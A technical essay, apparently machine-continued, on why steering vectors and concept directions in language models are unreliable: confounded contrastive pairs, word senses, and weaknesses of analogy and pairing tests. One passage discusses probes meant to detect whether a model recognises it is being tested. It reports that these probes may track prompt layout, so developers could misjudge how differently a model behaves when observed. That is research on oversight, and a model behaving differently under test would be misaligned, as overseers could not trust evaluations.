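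Another test used *New York Times* articles from mid-April to the end of June 2016 and Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender pairs. The words furthest toward the female end of the resulting direction were "herself", "ms", "her", "she" and "pregnant". The words furthest toward the male end were "his", "himself", "syndergaard", "baseball" and "pitching". Noah Syndergaard pitched for the New York Mets, and his name was almost as far toward the male end as "himself" (−0.38 against −0.39). The word "baseball" may lean male in these articles, but "he" and "his" probably also appeared in many baseball reports. If so, the step from "he" to "she" was partly a step away from baseball.

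Antoniak and Mimno also shuffled the pairs, so that "he" might be matched with "mother". Shuffling affects principal component analysis, the method they used, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation among the difference vectors. It doesn't affect the average difference vector. For gender, one direction dominated with the original pairs, but none did after shuffling. For social class, with pairs such as richest/poorest, the shuffled pairs fitted a single direction better than the original pairs did.

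Their last result suggests a problem for counterfactual pairs. They generated lists of related nouns at random and compared two lists at a time. The more similar the two lists were, the less of the variation a single direction explained (r = −0.67). The two words in a counterfactual pair should be as similar as possible, so the difference due to the concept is small and the noise is larger relative to it.

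### Confounds in pairs of prompts

Longer texts can express concepts that single words cannot, but they can also differ in more ways. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a training pair for positive sentiment in which one sentence is "I am happy today because it is sunny" and the other adds "not" and changes the weather to rain. The difference vector for this pair can include negation, length and weather as well as mood.

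Multiple-choice questions are easier to match, because both texts can contain the same question and differ only in the answer. The answer label can then become a confound. For example, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". The model answered "entailment" every time, so it was right on the entailment questions and wrong on the contradictions.

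Yuan and Vlachos wanted a steering vector that represented correct reasoning, so they subtracted the average internal vector for the model's failures from the average for its successes. But whether the model succeeded depended almost entirely on which label was correct, so the steering vector also contained the difference between the labels.

Steering with the vector raised accuracy on contradictions from 0% to 100%, as if it had repaired the model's reasoning. On questions that the model had answered with 99.6% accuracy, the same vector lowered accuracy to 40.4%, because the model now often answered "contradiction" instead. On three other reasoning tests, directly raising a label's score had the same effect as steering. Renaming the labels "A" and "B" did not help, because the difference vectors still lined up with the labels. The fall in accuracy was measured in only one small model, but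 the problem can arise whenever a model's failures are concentrated on one answer.

The layout of a prompt can cause similar confusion. Some researchers use linear probes to check whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Test questions often come from standard benchmarks with a recognisable layout, while ordinary users' prompts vary. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) controlled for layout in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by rewriting prompts in a different format and matching their lengths. It concludes that such probes may respond to the layout rather than to whether the model is being tested. This matters for safety because a developer who trusted the probe could overestimate how well the model distinguishes the two.

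Topic, style and the people in the examples can also be confounds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a direction for age that came mostly from examples of old men and therefore also changed gender. Suppose 90% of the old people in the examples are men but only half of the young people are. The average difference between old and young then includes 40% of the step from woman to man, however many examples there are.

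### Matching, varying and balancing

Matching the two texts in each pair more closely can reduce confounds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that give the model the same task, once as a request from a user and once as part of a test. The two prompts have the same style, length and topic, which should remove those three confounds, and layout too if it is the same. The pairs still differ in words such as "benchmark", so a probe could learn to recognise explicit mentions of testing and miss a test when the prompt doesn't mention it.

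Automatic checks can enforce some of the matching. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) generates 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of related words, such as BANK and TREASURY, and keeps only about 130. Its filters drop pairs if a clue gives away the answer or if the two lists differ in length by more than two tokens. They also merge near-duplicates. This matters because two nearly identical pairs have nearly the same noise, so averaging them removes little of it. Filters can only remove confounds that someone has thought of and knows how to measure.

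Templates make the match even closer. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) puts 100 different subjects into sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", so the subject and grammar are the same within each pair. But all 100 pairs for emotion use the words "happy" and "sad", so averaging over the pairs doesn't remove other differences between these words, such as how common they are. The template for distance also adds a difference in length, since "far away" has one more word than "nearby".

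Varying the pairs addresses this problem. If some pairs used "cheerful" and "gloomy" and others "delighted" and "miserable", many of the differences between "happy" and "sad" would become noise that averaging can reduce, rather than a confound shared by every pair. Varying the pairs helps most if the confound goes in opposite directions in different pairs. In the worked example, suppose the confound is 0.5 in three quarters of the pairs and −0.5 in the rest. The average confound is then 0.25, and the highest possible cosine with the target rises from 0.89 to 0.97. With an even split, the confound would cancel completely. In a list of gender pairs, pairs like widower/widow could help offset a confound in word frequency, although rare words such as "widower" are less likely to be single tokens.

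A direction is less likely to reflect a peculiarity of one dataset if other datasets give a similar direction. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors that are meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually led to its answer. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors from GPQA, MMLU and pooled data had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91. However, GPQA and MMLU both consist of multiple-choice questions, so their vectors could share a confound from that format. A vector from another dataset did not align with any of these, but it came from a much earlier layer, so the comparison is not quite fair.

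Balancing means making a confound equally common on both sides. Yuan and Vlachos suggest including equal numbers of successes and failures for each label, or swapping the labels in half of the examples. In the example about age, the proportion of men would have to be the same among the old and the young. Balancing can remove a known confound completely from the average, even if individual pairs still have it. But *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that hidden imbalances can remain after researchers have balanced everything they thought of. Some combinations are also hard to balance. For example, only very unusual German text would contain as many lower-case nouns as capitalised ones.

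Since no list of confounds is complete, testing the finished direction also helps. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) studies directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing because a request is unethical. To test whether a direction instead represented the topic of the prompts, the researchers rewrote the 32 prompts used to build it, keeping the topic the same but changing the kind of refusal. They then rebuilt the direction from the new prompts and used it to steer Gemma-2-9B-IT on 50 harmful requests. They concluded that the directions mainly track the reason the model gives for refusing. This is good evidence that topic doesn't explain the directions, but it doesn't rule out other confounds.

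Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tested directions for gender using pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". He swapped the part of the model's internal state that lay along the direction and checked whether the predicted colour changed accordingly. This shows whether the direction contains enough information about gender, but a direction that also contained other information would pass too, so he also measured the direction's effects on unrelated sentences about US politics and simple facts. He notes that the approach only suits concepts for which there are pairs that differ in almost nothing else. In a later update, he added that his method for finding directions worked much less well on pairs he made automatically by swapping pronouns and names in web text.

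Cleaner pairs can also be less realistic. *AmbiSteer* (2026) tries to make models recognise when a question about an image is ambiguous. It compares answers that acknowledge the ambiguity with answers that choose one interpretation. When the answers are written freely, they also differ in length and wording. A more controlled format gives a cleaner contrast but looks less like the text that the model will have to write. The paper tests both formats because either the cleaner contrast or the closer resemblance could matter more for steering.

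## Words with several meanings

A pair of words can match closely in one meaning but badly in another. "King" and "queen" are counterparts when they refer to monarchs. In chess, the king is the piece a player must protect, and the queen is the strongest piece. A queen can also be a bee or a rock band. A language model stores one output vector for each token, so the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" reflects all of these meanings.

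### One output vector for every meaning

The score of "king" after any text in the softmax formula is the dot product of the text's context vector with the output vector of "king". The score should be high after "Long live the", after "White castled to protect the", and after a list of playing cards that ends with the queen. These texts have little in common, so their context vectors probably differ a lot. To predict "king" after all of them, the model needs an output vector for "king" that points partly in the direction of each context vector.

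The surname is a partial exception because it belongs mostly to the separate token "King". It affects the capitalisation concept instead, because changing "king" to "King" capitalises the word and also shifts its meaning from monarchs towards people such as Stephen King and Martin Luther King.

The context determines which parts of an output vector matter. In a text about chess, the chess part of "king" contributes most of the word's score. A difference vector is computed without a context, so it includes every part.

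### A weighted sum of meanings

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* that a word's vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word. The vector for "tie", for example, would be roughly a weighted sum of the vectors for the piece of clothing, the drawn match and the act of tying.

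These separate vectors don't exist, so Arora and colleagues tested the idea on invented words. They took two unrelated words, counted every occurrence of either as the same new word, and computed a vector for it from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The new vector lay close to the plane containing the two original vectors, with an average cosine of 0.97. A random vector with 300 numbers, like theirs, would typically have a cosine of about 0.08 with such a plane. The more common word had a weight of about 1. The weight of the rarer word fell with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so even a much rarer word had a noticeable effect.

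The explanation starts from a simple model of text in which each point has a topic, represented by a slowly drifting vector c, and a word with vector v appears with probability proportional to exp(c · v). The method fits the word vectors so that the dot product of two words approximates their pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often they appear together than chance would predict.

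1. Suppose that one sense accounts for a share p of a word's occurrences, and that a neighbour such as "throne" appears only with that sense.
2. "Throne" appears near the whole word exactly as often as near that sense, but the whole word is 1/p times as common. Its mutual information with "throne" is therefore lower by log(1/p).
3. The word's vector has to fit these reduced values for the neighbours of every sense. If the senses are unrelated, the best fit is roughly the sum of the sense vectors, each multiplied by 1 − c log(1/p), where c is now a small positive constant.

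The version Arora and colleagues published in 2018 uses a modified model and proves a different rule, in which each sense's weight equals its share of the word's occurrences. For vectors trained with GloVe, a widely used method, the predictions had an average cosine of 0.91 with the actual vectors of merged words. The average fell to 0.77 when they merged most of the vocabulary. A test with real senses from WordNet gave 0.72 to 0.76.

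The lower figures for real senses are not surprising, because the proof in the 2016 version assumes that no neighbour appears with both senses. The chess piece is named after the monarch, and "queen" and "castle" appear near both. The experiments used older word vectors, which come from counts of neighbouring words, so they don't test a language model's output vectors. Those may well behave similarly, because a language model's last step has the same exponential form as the model of text.

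Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to recover the senses. They approximated each of about 60,000 word vectors by a weighted sum of at most five vectors from a shared list of about 2,000, and an algorithm chose both the list and the weights. They call the vectors on the list "atoms of discourse". The words nearest to an atom give an idea of its topic.

| Word | Words near each of its five atoms |
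|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse; season, teams; scoreline, goalless; wires, cables; operatic, soprano |
| spring | beginning, until; dampers, brakes; flower, flowers; creek, brook; humid, winters |
| bank | hsbc, citibank; believe, own; river, tributaries; masjid, chowk; hermetic, occult |

The algorithm found the clothing and drawn-match senses of "tie" and both main senses of "bank" without a list of senses to work from. It also made mistakes, such as linking "tie" to opera.

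A larger test covered 200 words with 704 senses, each described by eight related words. For each word, the program saw 20 senses, a mix of the word's true senses and random senses of other words, and had to choose four. On average 63% of its choices were correct, compared with about 18% for guessing, and it found 70% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well.

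### What this does to a difference vector

Suppose the monarch accounts for 90% of the uses of "king" and 60% of the uses of "queen". Let r be the royal content that the two monarchs share, g the step from male to female, and k and q the words' other senses. If the weights equal the shares, then

- king = 0.9 r + 0.1 k
- queen = 0.6 (r + g) + 0.4 q
- queen − king = 0.6 g − 0.3 r + 0.4 q − 0.1 k.

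The royal content should have cancelled, but −0.3 of it remains. The difference also includes the other senses of "queen", such as the queen bee. Steering a model with this pair alone would make the text more female, less royal and slightly more about bees.

The logarithmic rule gives a different result. The following table uses c = 0.2 and assumes that r, g, k and q all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

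| Rule for the weights | g | r | q | k | Cosine with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of occurrences | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.76 |
| Logarithmic | 0.90 | −0.08 | 0.82 | −0.54 | 0.67 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the royal content almost cancels because the monarch sense has a weight near 1 in both words. But the rarer senses have much more weight, so the difference vector is further from the gender direction.

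Both words can refer to a playing card, a chess piece or a size of bed, and what these senses have in common also cancels if their weights are similar. "Queen" can also mean a bee or a band, and these senses have no counterpart in "king". If the monarch sense had a weight of 0.6 in both words, it would contribute 0.6 g to the difference. This is shorter than g but points the same way, which is all the definition of a concept direction requires.

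Park and colleagues' steering experiment also mixes senses of "king". One of its 15 contexts is about a deck of cards, and two are about lions, where "king" is a figure of speech. In a deck of cards, replacing the king with the queen gives the next card down, and it is unclear what changing only the gender would mean. But the steering raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equally in all 15 contexts, including "Long live the" and the card context, even though the text about cards had already mentioned the queen.

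### When averaging over pairs helps

For any pair, let s be the content that the two words share in the intended sense and t the step for the target concept. If the intended sense has weight a in the first word and b in the second, the difference vector is

b t + (b − a) s + (other senses of the second word − other senses of the first).

Averaging greatly reduces the contribution of a sense that occurs in only one pair. With the 11 pairs that Park and colleagues used for gender, the 0.4 q from "queen" shrinks to about 0.04 q. The leftover royal content shrinks in the same way, because the other pairs are about actors or relatives.

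Averaging doesn't remove a confound that the leftovers share. Every word in the gender pairs refers to a person, so the shared content s always includes being a person. If b is smaller than a by 0.1 on average, the average difference vector includes −0.1 times the component for being a person.

The same problem arises if all the words on one side have a similar second meaning. "Man" can mean people in general and "actor" can mean either sex, while "woman" and "actress" refer only to women. A list with many pairs of this kind gives a direction that runs partly from general to specific. The -ed form of every regular verb also has two uses, as a past tense ("she added salt") and as a participle ("she has added salt"). All 47 of Park and colleagues' pairs for the -ed form could therefore give exactly the same direction without separating the past tense from the participle.

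Choosing words with only one meaning would help more than adding pairs. Gladkova and colleagues did something like this for their grammar lists, but not for their list of male and female words. But words with one meaning tend to be rarer, and therefore less likely to be single tokens.

### Pieces of words

When words are split into tokens, a token can have more meanings than the word it spells, because it can also begin other words. If output vectors are weighted sums of vectors for each meaning, LLaMA-2's vector for the French word "est" has parts for its two French meanings, "is" and "east", and for English words that begin with the token, such as "estuary" and "estrogen". The vector for "bas" likewise has a part for "basalt".

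The single-token rule excludes words that are split into several tokens, such as "princess", because they have no output vector of their own, but it doesn't exclude words with several meanings. "Est" passes because it is a single token, whatever else the model uses that token for.

A model's predictions can also include word fragments. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", LLaMA-2's five most likely tokens included "em" and "r", which Park and colleagues interpret as the beginnings of words such as "emperor", "ruler" and "royal". "Em" was still in the top five after the largest push towards female. By then it could have been the beginning of "empress", so the token doesn't indicate the gender, although the definition assumes that every output does.

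### Taking vectors in context

The obvious remedy is to compare the words inside sentences that make their meaning clear. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* does this by replacing pairs of tokens with pairs of prompts. For each pair, it subtracts the model's internal vector for one prompt from its vector for the other. It scales each difference to a standard length before adding them up, so that a pair with an unusually long difference doesn't dominate the sum.

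This can only work if the internal vectors separate the meanings. In an example from *ICA Lens* (2026), GPT-2 Small processes a text with four uses of "bank", some about money and some about a river. All four start with the same vector, and their vectors move apart from layer to layer as the model adds information from the context.

Recent models use context to work out meanings. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the right WordNet sense for 4,861 words in context. GPT-5.5 was right 95.6% of the time, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%. The models chose from a list of possible senses, which makes the task easier.

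However, it is often unclear where one sense ends and another begins. For 100 ambiguous words, Philippov and colleagues count an average of 4.44 senses in WordNet but 3.24 in five professional dictionaries. In Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), *WiC is Not WSD*, six open models judged whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. When the correct answers followed WordNet's fine distinctions and the models were given no list of senses, they were right only 67–68% of the time on average. Many errors occurred because the models divided senses differently from the annotators, for example by separating a social club from a club's governing body. The number of terms in a weighted sum of senses therefore depends partly on how finely one chooses to divide a word's meanings.

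Correct answers also don't show how far apart the vectors are. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured this distance in three models. They put each word, such as "bank" or "bear", in two sentences that gave it different meanings, then calculated the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two internal vectors.

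| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers, while the next-word predictions kept diverging until the last layer. The late layers therefore still contain the difference in meaning, even though cosine distance shows less of it. This suggests using the middle layers to get clean difference vectors, but Park and colleagues' theorems don't apply there.

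It is unclear how much of this distance comes from meaning. The models read from left to right, so the vector for a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. In the example sentence "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so the vector for "bank" can't reflect the mention of a river. For comparison, Scott and colleagues measured reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances, but those sentences contain the same words. A better comparison would use a word with the same meaning in two unrelated sentences.

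Word order also matters when building pairs. Comparing the vectors at "king" and "queen" in "The king inherited the throne" and "The queen inherited the throne" doesn't help, because the words that clarify the meaning come too late to affect those vectors. "The throne passed to the king" would work better.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies in Llama-2-7b, the model that Park and colleagues used. They placed the same phrase before every word in a task, such as "You will have to pay in" for currencies. Without that phrase, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because the model did not treat words such as "real" as money. But the phrases slightly reduced accuracy for common capitals and for nationalities, where the words are less ambiguous.

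Even with context, the arithmetic found the right word only 47% of the time on questions such as Athens − Greece + China when it used the model's internal vectors. Attention heads are parts of the model that move information between positions in a text. Feucht and colleagues built a matrix from 80 heads that copy the meaning of earlier words, and multiplying the vectors by this matrix raised accuracy to 80%. Much of the interference probably came from surface information, such as spelling, that remained in the vectors even when the meaning was clear.

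Taking vectors in context also leaves the output vectors unchanged. "Queen" has one output vector for the monarch, the card and the bee, so adding a given vector in the last layer shifts the word's score by the same amount in every context. An intervention in an earlier layer can have different effects in different contexts, because the later layers process the altered vector together with the rest of the text.

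### Word senses and superposition

Arora and colleagues describe the senses in a word's vector as being in "superposition". Neural network researchers now mostly use this word differently, to mean that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. A single neuron can then respond to several unrelated features.

The two problems have different causes. Models pack many features together because they have too few dimensions, so a larger model could do this less. The senses of "queen" share an output vector because English spells them the same way, and they would still share it in a model with unlimited dimensions. Arora and colleagues' atoms involve both problems, since each word's vector combines several senses and the 2,000 atoms have to fit into 300 dimensions, where at most 300 vectors can be at right angles to each other.

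If the same neuron responds to a bank that lends money and to a river bank, researchers often attribute this to the model packing several concepts into one neuron, but the neuron may simply respond to the word "bank". To try to tell these explanations apart, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neuron activity for 407 ambiguous words in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The same word with two different meanings consistently produced more similar activity than two different words with the same meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

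They divided this gap by the full range, from the same word with the same meaning to different words with different meanings. The result fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2, so the word itself had less influence as the model processed the context, though it still had some.

Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate concepts that a model packs into the same dimensions, did not fully separate the senses. Between 18% and 36% of the active features responded about equally to both senses of a word. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many features had almost the same share of these features, which suggests that the overlap was not caused by having too few features.

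This share probably overstates the problem, because a feature for singular nouns should respond equally to both senses of "bank". One of Ait Hou and Hwa's examples is a feature that responded to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". They interpret the feature as representing the form of a word, but these words have no obvious form in common.

They also found that much of the effect of word form lies in a few directions. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activity for its synonyms from the activity for the word itself, which should cancel the meaning and leave the form. Removing the 20 main directions among these differences narrowed the gap between same-word and same-meaning similarity by 37–51% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1B. They did not test whether removing these directions also makes the difference vectors of pairs such as king/queen more parallel.

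## Testing whether the pairs share one direction

Park and colleagues' definition requires all the difference vectors of a concept to be parallel. In practice they never are, so researchers have to decide how nearly parallel is enough. That depends on what they compare the pairs with. A cosine similarity of 0.3 would be low for the vectors of two synonyms but high for two unrelated difference vectors, which usually have a cosine near 0.

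### Analogies without a shared direction

In the classic analogy test, the word nearest to scream + (debugging − debug) should be "screaming". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, points out that the test can succeed even if debugging − debug and screaming − scream have nothing in common. "Scream" and "screaming" appear in similar texts, so "screaming" may be the nearest word anyway once the test excludes "scream".

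Linzen answered the questions from the 2013 test using several methods that ignore or misuse the difference vector. One method ignored the example pair and chose the nearest neighbour of a question word such as "scream", which answered 70% of the questions about plurals correctly. Subtracting the difference vector instead of adding it still gave 45% correct answers. When he allowed words from the question as answers, the ordinary arithmetic returned the question word 93% of the time.

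He compared three sets of word vectors, which differed in how many neighbouring words the training method looked at.

| Neighbours on each side | Accuracy with the difference vector | Accuracy with the nearest neighbour only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 11% | 42 points |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 36 points |
| 10 | 58% | 25% | 33 points |

The set that gained the most from the difference vector gives the best evidence of a shared direction, even though it had the lowest accuracy.

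Accuracy fell by 11 points on average when Linzen reversed the questions. It fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, and from 69% to 17% for US cities and their states. Reversal should make no difference, because if two vectors are parallel, so are their opposites. The changes correlated with those of the nearest-neighbour method (r = 0.72), so they probably reflect how many other words lie near the answer.

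### The three parts of an analogy score

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain these results by splitting the analogy score into three parts. Let a and a\* be the example pair and b and b\* the pair in the question, with difference vectors o_a = a\* − a and o_b = b\* − b. Apart from a correction for length, the score of the right answer is

(b + o_a) · b\* = b · b\* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b.

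The term b · b\* measures the similarity between the two words in the question, such as "scream" and "screaming". Only o_a · o_b measures whether the difference vectors agree. The remaining term, o_a · b, doesn't depend on the answer.

Suppose that all word vectors have length 1, that "scream" and "screaming" have a cosine of 0.8, and that the vector from "debug" to "debugging" is at right angles to both. The three terms are then 0.8, 0 and 0. The answer is still "screaming" if no other permitted word scores above 0.8, even though the two difference vectors are at right angles to each other.

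Fournier and colleagues calculated the three terms for the 40 relations in BATS, using word vectors trained on Google News. The similarity of the two words was the largest term. The agreement between difference vectors was always positive but almost always smaller. They also cite Levy and Goldberg, who in 2014 tried choosing the word whose difference from b was closest to parallel to o_a. This failed on questions where the ordinary arithmetic gave the correct answer.

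The same algebra shows why the arithmetic usually returns the question word. For vectors of length 1, let c be the cosine between b and b\*.

1. The point b + o_a is closer to b\* than to b if (b + o_a) · (b\* − b) is positive.
2. This expression equals o_a · o_b − (1 − c), so o_a · o_b has to be larger than 1 − c.
3. The squared length of o_b is 2(1 − c). If o_a is equally long, o_a · o_b is 2(1 − c) times the cosine between the two difference vectors.
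4. That cosine therefore has to be larger than 0.5.

In the Google News vectors, the average cosine between difference vectors was about 0.3 for inflections such as plurals and verb forms, and lower for other relations. This is too low for analogy arithmetic to reach the right word unless the question word is excluded. But it is well above 0, so a relation can fail the analogy test and still have a shared direction.

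An overall accuracy score also depends on which relations the test includes. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe scored 75% on the 2013 analogy test but below 30% on BATS. About a quarter of the 2013 questions concern national capitals, and another eighth concern US cities. BATS gives equal weight to 40 relations, many of them harder. Fournier and colleagues found that GloVe answered 65% of the BATS questions about inflection correctly, but only 28% of those about general knowledge, 17% of those about word formation and 8% of those about dictionary relations such as synonyms. A good score on capitals and plurals is therefore little reason to expect a direction for other concepts.

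### Leaving out one pair

Park and colleagues avoided analogies and tested the difference vectors directly. For each of their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, they took four steps.

1. Leave out one pair, such as king/queen.
2. Average the difference vectors of the other pairs and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Project the difference vector of the omitted pair onto this direction, using the causal inner product.
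4. Repeat this for every pair, and compare the projections with those of 100,000 random word pairs.

Leaving the tested pair out of the average matters because each vector in an average contributes to its direction. If the gender direction were computed with king/queen included, that pair's difference vector would partly align with that direction even if it had nothing in common with the other pairs.

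For 26 concepts, the real pairs had clearly larger projections than the random ones. The exception was thing to part, as in bus/seats. Park and colleagues present the results as histograms and give no numerical threshold for passing. They call thing to part the only exception in the main text, but in an appendix they write "some concepts, such as" it, so one or two others may have been borderline.

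The test shows that the pairs have something in common, but not that they are nearly parallel. A projection measures only how far a vector extends along the direction, not how far it extends sideways. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 10) both have a projection of 1 onto the first axis, but (1, 10) is almost perpendicular to that axis.

With this inner product, even a pair weakly aligned with the concept direction stands out from random pairs. Because the formula uses the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary, the projections of random pairs have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. Random difference vectors typically have a length of √(2 × 4,096), or about 91. A pair with this length and a cosine of only 0.1 with the concept direction would have a projection of about 9, more than six standard deviations above the random average.

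### Countries and capitals

Random pairs are also a weak comparison because their words do not come from the same two groups as the words in the real pairs. Country names appear in similar texts, and so do capital names, so each group may occupy its own region of the space. If so, a vector from any country to any capital goes from one region to the other, even when the capital belongs to a different country.

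In the following invented example, the first number is 0 for countries and 3 for capitals. The second represents a connection to France, and the third a connection to China.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| France | (0, 1, 0) |
| Paris | (3, 1, 0) |
| China | (0, 0, 1) |
| Beijing | (3, 0, 1) |

The difference vectors for France/Paris and China/Beijing are both (3, 0, 0), so their cosine is 1. The vectors for the wrong pairs, France/Beijing and China/Paris, are (3, −1, 1) and (3, 1, −1). Their cosine is still 0.64, because most of their length comes from the country-to-capital difference they share.

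Suppose a model swaps the vectors for "Paris" and "Beijing". The correct pairs then have a cosine of 0.64, while random word pairs have a cosine near 0. The model would easily pass a comparison with random pairs, even though it has matched each country with the wrong capital.

The colour concept may have passed Park and colleagues' test for this reason, since the step from "ant" to "black" probably resembles the step from "ant" to "green". Words for parts, such as "seat", have much less in common than colour words do, which may be why the thing-to-part concept failed.

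In a counterfactual pair, which two words are matched matters more than which group each word belongs to. If the vector from "king" to "woman" fitted the gender direction as well as the vector from "king" to "queen", the test would be detecting a general difference between male and female words, and would give no evidence that the rest of the meaning had stayed the same.

### Comparing correct pairs with shuffled ones

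Fournier and colleagues therefore use two measures. Their offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the difference vectors of a relation. If o_i is the difference vector of pair i, rescaled to length 1, and there are N pairs,

OCS = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ o_i · o_j, where the sum is over all i ≠ j.

It is 1 if all the difference vectors are parallel and about 0 if they have nothing in common.

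The pairing consistency score (PCS) measures whether the correct pairs agree more than wrong pairs made from the same words. To calculate it, they keep the first words in place and shuffle the second words, so that France might go with Beijing and China with Ottawa. No word keeps its correct partner. They make 50 shuffled sets and compare the cosines within each set with the cosines among the correct pairs:

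PCS = (1/50) × Σ AUC(cosines of the correct pairs, cosines of a shuffled set).

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a cosine chosen at random from the correct pairs is higher than one chosen at random from the shuffled pairs. For example, if three correct pairs have cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 with each other, and three shuffled pairs have cosines of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the cosine from the correct pairs is higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.89. An AUC of 0.5 means that the cosines of the correct pairs tend to be no higher than those of the shuffled pairs.

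In the France and China example, both versions of the model have fairly high concentration, but the confused model has a pairing consistency of 0 because its wrong pairs are closer to parallel than its correct ones.

The table below gives the results for the Google News vectors. Each row is an average over ten relations. For the fourth column, Fournier and colleagues replaced the first word of every pair with a random word.

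| Type of relation | OCS, correct pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | OCS, random first words | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (album, albums) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.090 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (able, unable) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.075 | 0.679 |
| General knowledge (Austria, Vienna) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.204 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations (synonyms, opposites) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.069 | 0.539 |

Pairs of random words had a concentration of 0.000, so all four types of relation would pass a comparison with random pairs on average. But for general knowledge, shuffling removed only about a seventh of the concentration, and replacing the first words with random ones raised it slightly, so most of the apparent agreement came from the second words being similar to each other.

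For inflection, by contrast, shuffling removed more than 60% of the concentration, and a cosine from the correct pairs was higher than one from the shuffled pairs 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the vector from a singular noun to its own plural is more regular than the vector to another noun's plural. But the average cosine of 0.295 is far from the exact agreement the definition requires.

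The ranking of word vectors also depends on the measure. Numberbatch, which combines text with a database of general knowledge, scored 36% on analogies about inflection, compared with 69% for the Google News vectors, but it had the highest pairing consistency, at 0.924.

Fournier and colleagues also tested the token vectors of GPT-2, which uses the same vectors for input and output. Pairing consistency was 0.651 for inflection and 0.732 for word formation, but close to chance for general knowledge (0.513) and dictionary relations (0.508). LLaMA-2 is much larger than GPT-2, so its vectors may score higher.

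Park and colleagues cite Fournier and colleagues to justify averaging the pairs, but compare them only with random pairs. Most of the BATS concepts they used are grammatical, so many would probably pass the stricter test. Gender is less certain, because BATS lists male and female words under general knowledge. The results above are averages, so gender could still score much higher than the rest of that group.

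Pairing consistency can be high even when the cosines are low, because it measures the cosines of the correct pairs relative to those of shuffled pairs. It also can't detect a confound that all the pairs share, such as the capital letter in German nouns, because shuffling leaves it in every pair.

### Comparing the direction with a classifier

Liu and colleagues used the word pairs for the same 27 concepts to check whether difference vectors agree with linear classifiers. For each concept, they computed a difference vector from a model's internal vectors for the words and trained a classifier to tell the two sides of the concept apart. They then took the dot product of every difference vector with every classifier's weights, after rescaling both.

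The theory predicts values near 1 when the vector and the classifier belong to the same concept, and lower values otherwise. The 27-by-27 table was close to this pattern in the Pythia and LLaMA-2 models. There are further results for LLaMA-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

This is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it seems, because the classifier is trained on the same pairs that define the difference vector. If the word vectors were random, equally long and at right angles to each other, a classifier could still separate the first word of each pair from the second, and its weights would point along the average difference vector. The values would then be close to 1 for matching concepts, even though the pairs had no regularity, and close to 0 for different concepts, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles.

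Running the same procedure on pairs that have no concept in common would provide a helpful null baseline. If random pairs produced a similar table, the pattern would be little evidence about concepts. Testing each classifier on pairs it had not seen would also be more informative.

### Agreement and the reliability of steering

The agreement between difference vectors also has practical consequences. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun tested whether this agreement predicts how well steering works. He studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions about the model's preferences and attitudes. In one question, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week, which tests whether it prefers smaller immediate rewards.

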